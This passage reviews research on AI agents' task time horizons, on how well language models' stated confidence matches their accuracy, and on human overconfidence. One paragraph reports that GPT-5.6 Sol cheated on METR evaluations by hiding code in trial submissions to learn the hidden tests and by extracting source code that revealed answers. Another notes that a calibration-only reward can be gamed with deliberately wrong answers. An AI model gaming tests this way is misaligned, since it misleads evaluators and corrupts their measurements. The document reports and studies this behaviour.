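The 99% figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The 50% figure also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so length wasn't the main reason for the difference.

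A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't measure how far ahead the agent looks. METR gives the example of repairing a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. An engineer might spend eight hours on this without planning more than one fix ahead, because she can't see the next problem until she has solved the current one. Instead, she needs to remember what she has tried and notice when a fix hasn't worked.

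Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons to better reasoning, better tool use, and greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks. Deeper look-ahead may be part of better reasoning, but time horizons don't measure it separately.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how much OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra depends on writing things down by giving it questions that it must answer without a written chain of thought. The model's 50% horizon on these questions is probably 15 to 40 minutes, although it solves so much of the test that the true figure could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. The researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade. The improvement was clearest on tasks that need several dependent steps, such as following a chain of look-ups, so models are getting better at this kind of thinking even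 when they can't write out the steps.

### The trend since 2023

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and found faster recent growth. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

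The table shows some of its estimates. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
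| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By early March, she thought that forecast was much too conservative. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

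METR then built a new set of tasks, some far longer and some more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. If the old seven-month doubling had continued from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the horizon in November 2026 would have been about eight hours.

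Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. One task was to design a new test of AI systems that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

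Designing a useful test probably requires more foresight than fixing a program. The designer has to anticipate how future models will behave, how they might cheat, and whether the score will be informative, and no program can immediately check whether the design is right. The models' weak results at test design are therefore evidence that people plan further ahead, although there are few tasks of this kind and the models are improving at them too.

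### Doubts about the numbers

The confidence intervals are wide mainly because there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticized the original suite for having only 14 tasks in a range that mattered for the best models of the time, so that one or two extra successes could move the horizon a lot. It also pointed out that many of these were cybersecurity contests and that METR had published descriptions of the tasks. A company could have raised its score by training on similar contests. The January update increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

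The human times are uncertain as well. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for this. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A constant error in the human times moves every model's horizon up or down together, so it doesn't change the rate of growth. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

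Difficulty also doesn't always rise steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a steady relationship between human time and difficulty. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model can therefore progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

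This makes some of the progress between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 look more impressive than it was. It doesn't account for the later growth, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all later models were already past the easy stretch.

Cheating has also become a problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to learn what the final test contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these runs. An agent that finds a way to get a hidden test has arguably planned well, but the task was not meant to measure that kind of planning.

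All these doubts concern how well the number describes METR's own tasks, and other work may differ from those tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. METR later found that scores fell sharply when people judged the whole result instead of letting a program score it.

### Tasks from inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published evidence on messier work, using tasks its own researchers gave to agents. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

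OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of the research tasks estimated to take two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

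The writer and investor Ramez Naam considers these numbers a serious problem for forecasts based on METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length the chart implies. According to Faisal, the internal figures were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. The chart implied figures 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

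He took his implied figures from estimates, not from METR's own measurements. The estimates convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a time horizon. Critics objected that this index might not be the right measure, but a rough calculation without it gives a similar answer for OpenAI. If the 50% horizon is a 40-hour week and the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, the 80% horizon is eight hours, which is 30 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

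Other critics suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That might be true, but it can't explain the gap within OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra was among the models that reached a working week on METR's tasks.

The third objection Naam lists is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or to speed up code that is already as fast as it can be. Impossible tasks would lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

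The growth in success on longer tasks also looks better for the agents than the 80% figures do. If METR's curve, with the β of 0.86 used above, applied to OpenAI's tasks, a rise from 23% to 46% at a fixed length would mean that the 50% horizon had become about 3.4 times as long in eight months, doubling every four to five months. That is only a little slower than the trend on METR's tasks. So OpenAI's figures suggest that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests, but they don't clearly show that progress in real research is slow.

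Part of the remaining gap may arise because the two organisations measure different people's hours. METR times people who have never seen the project, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a job they would finish in three hours might take a newcomer two days. An agent that starts each session with little memory of the project is more like the newcomer.

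## How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

How far an agent gets through a long task depends partly on how well it judges its own work. The simplest way to test this is to ask a language model questions with known answers and compare its confidence with how often it is right. The result depends heavily on how researchers measure confidence.

### Four ways to measure confidence

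A language model gives a probability to every token it might write next, so researchers can read off the probability of each lettered option in a multiple-choice question. This works badly for open questions, because the model may split its probability between equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The probabilities also cluster near 1. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini gave its answer a probability of 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Correcting the probabilities against a sample of graded answers kept GPT-4o's calibration error below 5% on every benchmark in the study, but no correction can tell apart two answers that both have a probability of exactly 1.0.

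Researchers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works for any question, even when the developer keeps the model's probabilities private, but models mostly give round numbers. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes an experiment in which more than 75% of ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three values. A 0–20 scale gave more informative ratings. Irrelevant instructions can also shift the percentage. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that telling three models to answer as an expert or as a layman changed their stated confidence but not their accuracy.

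Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Any one date would have looked like a fact, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) used agreement to measure GPT-4's confidence on hard exam problems and found an average gap of about 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The method takes more computation, since every question needs several answers, and it fails when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time.

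Researchers can train a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer is right. To do this, they need access to that activity and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The probe may not work on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

These methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared three of them on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to reason. They also trained a second language model to judge the first model's answers. The familiar questions came from HotpotQA, which they used for training, and the new ones came from six other datasets. A lower calibration error is better, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

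| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, familiar questions | AUROC, familiar questions | Calibration error, new questions | AUROC, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The model got 63% of the familiar questions right and 54% of the new ones, so its stated percentages did no better than writing "100%" beside every answer. They also gave no indication of which answers were right. Its answer probabilities were just as overconfident, but they separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and better than the other three measures did. The probe was well calibrated on familiar questions but badly calibrated on new ones.

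The confidence that models state as a percentage is sometimes better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found a large difference for GPT-4. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a small difference in the same direction for GPT-4o and two Llama models. They warn that written reasoning makes the comparison unreliable, because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it will give C a very high probability even if the reasoning was doubtful.

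### The first tests, in 2022 and 2023

The best-known early study, Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the larger models' answer probabilities were well calibrated. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse.

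They then tested whether a model could judge its own answers. The model answered a question, saw its answer under the heading "Proposed Answer", and had to say whether it was true or false. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "True". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

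In a harder test, Kadavath and colleagues examined whether a model could tell, before answering, that it knew the answer. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, for example, they labelled the question "I know" 20 times and "I don't know" 10 times. They added an output to the model and trained it to predict these labels from the question alone, then tested its predictions on other kinds of task. The table shows the AUROC for the largest model.

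| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model trained only on trivia could therefore predict, to some extent, which problems it would solve in subjects it had not trained on. Its calibration carried over less well. It gave low probabilities to nearly all the passages, including those it could complete. Its probabilities rose when the prompt included a useful hint for a maths problem or a document containing the answer.

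OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that training on human feedback made GPT-4's calibration worse. Before this training, the model's answer probabilities on a set of multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy almost perfectly, with a calibration error of 0.007. Afterwards the error was 0.074. The model had not become less able, since its average score on the multiple-choice parts of various exams was 73.7% before the training and 74.0% after it.

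GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely than GPT-3.5's did on medical exam questions. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time when it gave a similar probability.

### How further training changes calibration

Kalai and colleagues explain why base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, tend to be calibrated. In this stage, a model learns to predict text and is penalised for giving a low probability to the text that actually comes next. If it regularly gave 90% to continuations that turned up 70% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the penalty, and training usually makes such simple improvements.

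*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that this calibration applies to the meanings of answers as well as to tokens. When base models answered without written reasoning, the share of samples that gave the same answer, even in different words, was a good guide to how often that answer was right. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer. Among three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the base version and a version trained on example answers were both fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on people's preferences between answers was not.

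Preference training rewards whichever answer people like better. It doesn't penalize a model for being 99% confident in answers that are right only 80% of the time. If people prefer a confident tone, as Michael and colleagues suggest they may, it also trains the model to sound confident.

Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the miscalibration of a model trained on human feedback simply by raising its temperature, which makes the probabilities it assigns more even. At the temperature they used, 2.5, a model that had given one of two options 99% would give it 86%. With two options, this adjustment never changes how the model ranks its answers by confidence, so it improves calibration without changing sensitivity.

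The chat format makes overconfidence worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six models identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as a user's. The models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. Presenting the model's answer as a user's improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. A user can try this by pasting an answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right. Xu and colleagues also reduced overconfidence by showing the model only the question and asking how confident it was, then requesting the answer in a separate prompt.

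### Recent models on easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and asked each to give its confidence as a number. Across all the question sets, the models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident when judging whether someone else's answer was true or made up, and on logic problems from the American law-school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

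These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed another, called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. Each question gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that this guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

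The models' guesses were nearly as good as they could be. Perfect guesses would have fallen within the range 56.8% of the time on average, and the models' guesses did so about 53% of the time. Nearly all of the error was therefore in the models' confidence, which changed with the difficulty of the questions, but not by enough. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people. Because of this pattern, a single figure for overconfidence, such as the 9 points in this study, depends as much on the questions as on the models. With more science trivia and fewer logic problems, the same models would have looked better calibrated, or even underconfident.

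The 20 models that Cacioli tested were mostly newer, and the most accurate were often not the best at withdrawing their wrong answers. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for selective withdrawal, excluding DeepSeek R1, which withdrew nearly everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy but second for selective withdrawal. On six trick questions, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, withdrew none of them and bet that all were right.

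Larger models were not consistently better at this either. In Cacioli's self-monitoring task, the gap between how often a model withdrew wrong answers and how often it withdrew right ones grew from 17 to 28 percentage points as the GPT-5.4 models got larger. The gap shrank from 30 to 11 points in the Qwen family and barely changed in Google's Gemma family. However, the largest Qwen model was specialized for programming, so size may not explain its low score.

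The wider evidence is just as uneven, according to Liu and colleagues' survey. Most studies report that larger models judge themselves better, but few have tested medium-sized ones. Further training doesn't always do much harm. In one comparison within the Llama 3 family, it left sensitivity almost unchanged and slightly lowered the meta-d′/d′ ratio, mainly on science questions. The choice of measure also matters, since in one study AUROC and this ratio ranked the models in opposite orders.

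### Conflicting results on reasoning

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The correlation between confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was within half a percentage point of its accuracy, while Claude Haiku 3's average confidence was 79.8% and its accuracy was 53.0%.

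The difference can't all be credited to reasoning training, because the chat models included small and older ones such as Claude Haiku 3 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In Cacioli's results, which allow closer comparisons, Qwen 80B Instruct withdrew wrong answers about 30 percentage points more often than right ones. The reasoning version, Qwen 80B Think, kept nearly all its answers, so its difference was under two points. Among DeepSeek's models, the reasoning model, R1, withdrew nearly all its answers, while V3.2, without long written reasoning, kept about 98% of its answers in the self-monitoring task.

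Damani and colleagues measured one model before and after reasoning training. Its accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The error fell because the model was almost always close to 100% confident and its accuracy moved nearer to that figure. Its stated confidence became slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance level. On the six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

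Other studies also disagree about whether reasoning improves calibration. Liu and colleagues describe one in which longer reasoning improved a model's answers but made its self-assessment less accurate, though the study used only tasks with digits. Damani and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning training often makes models worse at declining questions they can't answer, but also evidence that models become better calibrated when they review their reasoning for doubts. These findings are compatible if reasoning can help a model detect uncertainty but the usual training doesn't reward it for reporting that uncertainty.

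### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace some of language models' false statements to the first stage of training. A model can work out the spelling of a regular plural from other words, but not a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. They prove that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate should be expected to be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should make up at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. A system that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would not predict ordinary text well.

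Kalai and colleagues argue that later training, which could teach the model to admit ignorance, often teaches it to guess instead, because the field marks models the way many schools mark exams. A right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better strategy. Of ten influential benchmarks they sampled, they found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know".

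They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 in their text, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The expected score is zero at 75% and −0.6 points at 60%.

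Suppose two models have the same knowledge. Each model has a 95% chance of correctly answering each of 60 questions, and a 20% chance on each of 40 harder ones. One model declines to answer the 40 harder questions, and the other guesses.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Declines when unsure | Always answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 65 |
| 1 point | 54 | 30 |
| 3 points | 48 | −40 |

The model that guesses scores higher under the usual marking, although more than a third of its answers are wrong. A penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking, but it only helps a model that can tell the two groups of questions apart. A model whose confidence reflected only its overall accuracy would be 65% confident in every answer. With a 3-point penalty, its best option would be to decline all 100 questions and score zero.

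The testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark of this kind, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It has 6,000 factual questions and takes off a point for each error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Scores range from −100 to 100. At launch, the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 later that month. It answered just over half the questions correctly, but it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the rest instead of declining.

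One of Cacioli's tasks also gives credit for declining. A model can answer directly for full marks, ask for a hint and earn at most half marks, or decline and earn a quarter. Answering directly therefore scores better on average than declining when the chance of success is above 25%, and better than asking for a hint when it is above 50%, even if the hint guarantees a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli takes this as a sign that they don't adjust their approach to the difficulty of the question, but Sonnet averaged 0.91 points per question, so answering nearly everything was a good strategy. DeepSeek R1 declined 98.6% of the questions and averaged only 0.25.

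The incentive to guess explains why models answer when they should decline. It explains less well why the confidence percentages they state are too high. A student who guesses in an exam can still say afterwards that she was guessing, and if only her answer is marked, saying so doesn't affect her score.

### Training that rewards calibration

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated percentage counts. In their method, the model reasons, answers, considers how it might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

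c − (q − c)²

The second part is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100%, its reward is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, or 0.2 on average. If the model states 60%, its reward averages 0.36, the highest average possible for that answer. A model that states the true probability p averages p², so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

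Not every penalty has this property. If the reward is for calibration alone, a model can game it by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common measure, creates a similar problem. Its penalties are so heavy that an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, so the model would score higher by giving the deliberately wrong answer, which would get zero.

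The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with several paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the model had to notice what was missing. The table compares the results with those of the usual reward.

| | Untrained | Reward for right answers only | Reward for right answers and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
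| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC on HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and the rise in AUROC shows that the model got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, rather than just lowering all its percentages. Part of the improvement carried over to other datasets, but the calibration error there was still large, at 0.21. On some of these datasets, the model's confidence figures were also inconsistent. If it gives 70% confidence to one answer in one attempt and 60% to a different answer to the same question in another, at least one figure must be too high. Its confidence in competing answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA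 but often to more on other datasets.

A similar experiment on mathematics reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no change in accuracy. When the researchers first showed the model 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis, its calibration on other subjects improved further, but its accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from the effect of thinking about uncertainty, which helps to make sense of the conflicting results on reasoning. These are the calibration errors on HotpotQA:

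| | No analysis of uncertainty | Analysis of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Asking a model to consider its doubts helped a little, but rewarding it for calibration helped much more. The experiments used a single small model, so they don't show how much a leading model would gain.

### Training that makes expressed confidence faithful

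A model can also misreport how consistent its own answers are. Researchers use the term faithful calibration for a match between a model's stated confidence and its consistency. If a model names the same wrong capital city in 19 of 20 attempts and says it is 95% sure, it is badly calibrated, but its stated confidence matches its consistency. If it gave 20 different cities and said it was 95% sure each time, the two would not match.

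Gabrielle Liu, who led the survey, also led an attempt to train models for it. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had a model write a confidence score for each sentence of its answer. They measured how consistently its other attempts supported that sentence and rewarded scores that matched. They also asked the model to predict what share of its scores would match. If an answer's scores were better than average, training reinforced it more strongly, by a factor of

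1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A perfect prediction doubles the reinforcement. Another program then turns the scores into phrases such as "probably", so that the reader gets ordinary prose.

The researchers trained each model on 2,000 trivia questions and tested it on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. On their measure of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. The improvement generalised well, with scores above 0.80 on every dataset. Training on mathematics or on unanswerable questions instead of trivia gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81. The researchers also prompted leading models to express their uncertainty, without training them to do so. These models scored lower on faithfulness, with GPT-5 at 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70, but they answered far more questions correctly.

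Without the extra factor, the same training took Llama to 0.77 and left Qwen at 0.51, slightly below where it started. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewarding a model for judging its own performance made the difference. But some of the improvement may come from the extra weight the formula gives to better-than-average answers. A prediction that is wrong by 40 percentage points still gives a factor of 1.84, so nearly all of these answers get almost double weight, however well the model judged them.

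With the full method, the Llama model reported the consistency of its answers more faithfully than it did without the extra factor, but that consistency was a worse guide to whether the answers were right. Its Brier score, which compares the consistency of its answers with how often they are right, improved from 0.33 to 0.26 with the full method and to 0.20 without the extra factor.

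## People and models on the same self-assessment tests

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models and found them overconfident by an average of 9 percentage points. The claim that only people know what they know needs evidence that people do better, and psychologists have been measuring people's confidence for decades.

### How well people judge themselves

In 1977, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked volunteers whether each of twelve children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. The volunteers got 53% right, little better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%. In a similar test with share prices, volunteers got 47% right and were 65% confident. On easier questions the gap shrank, and people who got more than about 80% right were often underconfident. Michael and colleagues later found this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in language models.

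Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely. A harder test lowers a student's accuracy, but it lowers her confidence only as far as she notices the difficulty. If her accuracy falls from 90% to 60% while her confidence falls from 85% to 70%, she goes from 5 points underconfident to 10 points overconfident. Other psychologists think people overrate themselves because they want to think well of themselves. The models' results count somewhat against that explanation, since a language model presumably has no such desire, although it could have picked up overconfidence from people's writing.

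In 2008, Don Moore, who later worked on that study of language models, and Paul Healy argued that psychologists were using "overconfidence" for three different things. People can overestimate their own performance, wrongly place themselves above others, or be too sure that their beliefs are accurate.

People often overestimate their score on a test while underrating themselves against others, or the reverse. For example, someone might expect most people to get about 5 out of 10 on a quiz. After a hard quiz in which everyone gets 2, she might guess that she got 3 and the others got 4, because she knows less about how they did and relies more on her expectation. She has overestimated her score but thinks she did worse than everyone else. After an easy quiz in which everyone gets 9, she might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others, underestimating her score but thinking she did better than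 everyone else.

Excessive certainty is more consistent than overestimation. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile, it typically contains the number only about half the time. Researchers also ask people to state their confidence as a percentage after each answer, which is the usual measure for language models too. This measure mixes excessive certainty with overestimation.

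### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The best-known claim about human self-assessment is that the least skilled people overrate themselves most. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, logic and grammar. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but thought they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to produce a right answer as to recognise one, so those who lack the skills can't recognise their own mistakes. After a short lesson in logic, the weakest students judged their own tests more accurately, which fits this explanation.

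In 2002, Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller replied that regression to the mean would produce much of the pattern if most people also think they are above average. Suppose everyone, skilled or not, estimates her own percentile like this:

estimate = 66 + 0.2 × (true percentile − 50)

People in the bottom quarter are at the 12.5th percentile on average, so their average estimate is 58.5, which is 46 points too high. People in the top quarter are at the 87.5th percentile on average, and their average estimate is 73.5, which is 14 points too low. The errors differ this much even though everyone is equally insensitive to their own ability.

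In 2021, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Tom Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic tests with much larger groups. The explanation that best fitted the results was that weak performers were also worse at telling whether a particular answer was right. So Kruger and Dunning were probably right that the effect exists, but their famous graph exaggerates it. The graph also shows that even skilled people have only a rough idea of how good they are.

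### Who is well calibrated

Some people do much better. American weather forecasters have published daily chances of rain since 1965, and studies in the 1970s found that it rained on about as many days as their percentages implied. In 1987, Gideon Keren found that expert bridge players were also well calibrated when they judged whether they would make their contracts, while amateurs were overconfident. Forecasters and bridge players repeatedly make the same kind of judgment and soon find out whether they were right.

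Most people rarely get feedback like that. A doctor may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home, and she has reasons to treat an unlikely illness as if it were likely. In a 1981 study of 1,531 patients with coughs, doctors estimated each patient's chance of having pneumonia, and fewer than one in five of the patients they rated most likely to have it did.

### Five tasks for people and chatbots

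Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same five tasks. The participants predicted the winners of American football games and Oscars, guessed what quick sketches depicted, and answered two sets of trivia questions. One set was about popular culture and the other about an unnamed university, so nobody could look up those answers. They rated their confidence in each answer and estimated how many they had got right.

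In the football task, 502 people predicted 60.6% of the games correctly on average and estimated that they would get 58.7% right. These averages were close because overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. A typical person's estimate was off by about 16 percentage points. ChatGPT's estimates were off by about 9 points, based on only nine weeks of results.

Over all five tasks, Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of this kind of error. The models' errors were smaller than people's in 13, larger in seven and about the same in four. The two Claude models did better than people every time, but they took part only in the trivia tasks. The worst result was Gemini's on the sketches, where it overestimated itself more than Kruger and Dunning's weakest students had. It predicted that it would recognise 10 of the 20 sketches, recognised about one, and afterwards estimated that it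 had recognised 14.

In the last three tasks, participants estimated their scores twice, once after a few practice questions and again after the main task. The table shows how many answers each estimate was off by, on average.

| | Sketches (20) | Popular culture (22) | University (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95, then 2.36 | 3.51, then 3.72 | 4.84, then 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47, then 3.67 | 3.39, then 3.42 | 6.39, then 6.62 |
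| Gemini | 9.10, then 13.47 | 4.94, then 6.65 | 1.57, then 3.58 |
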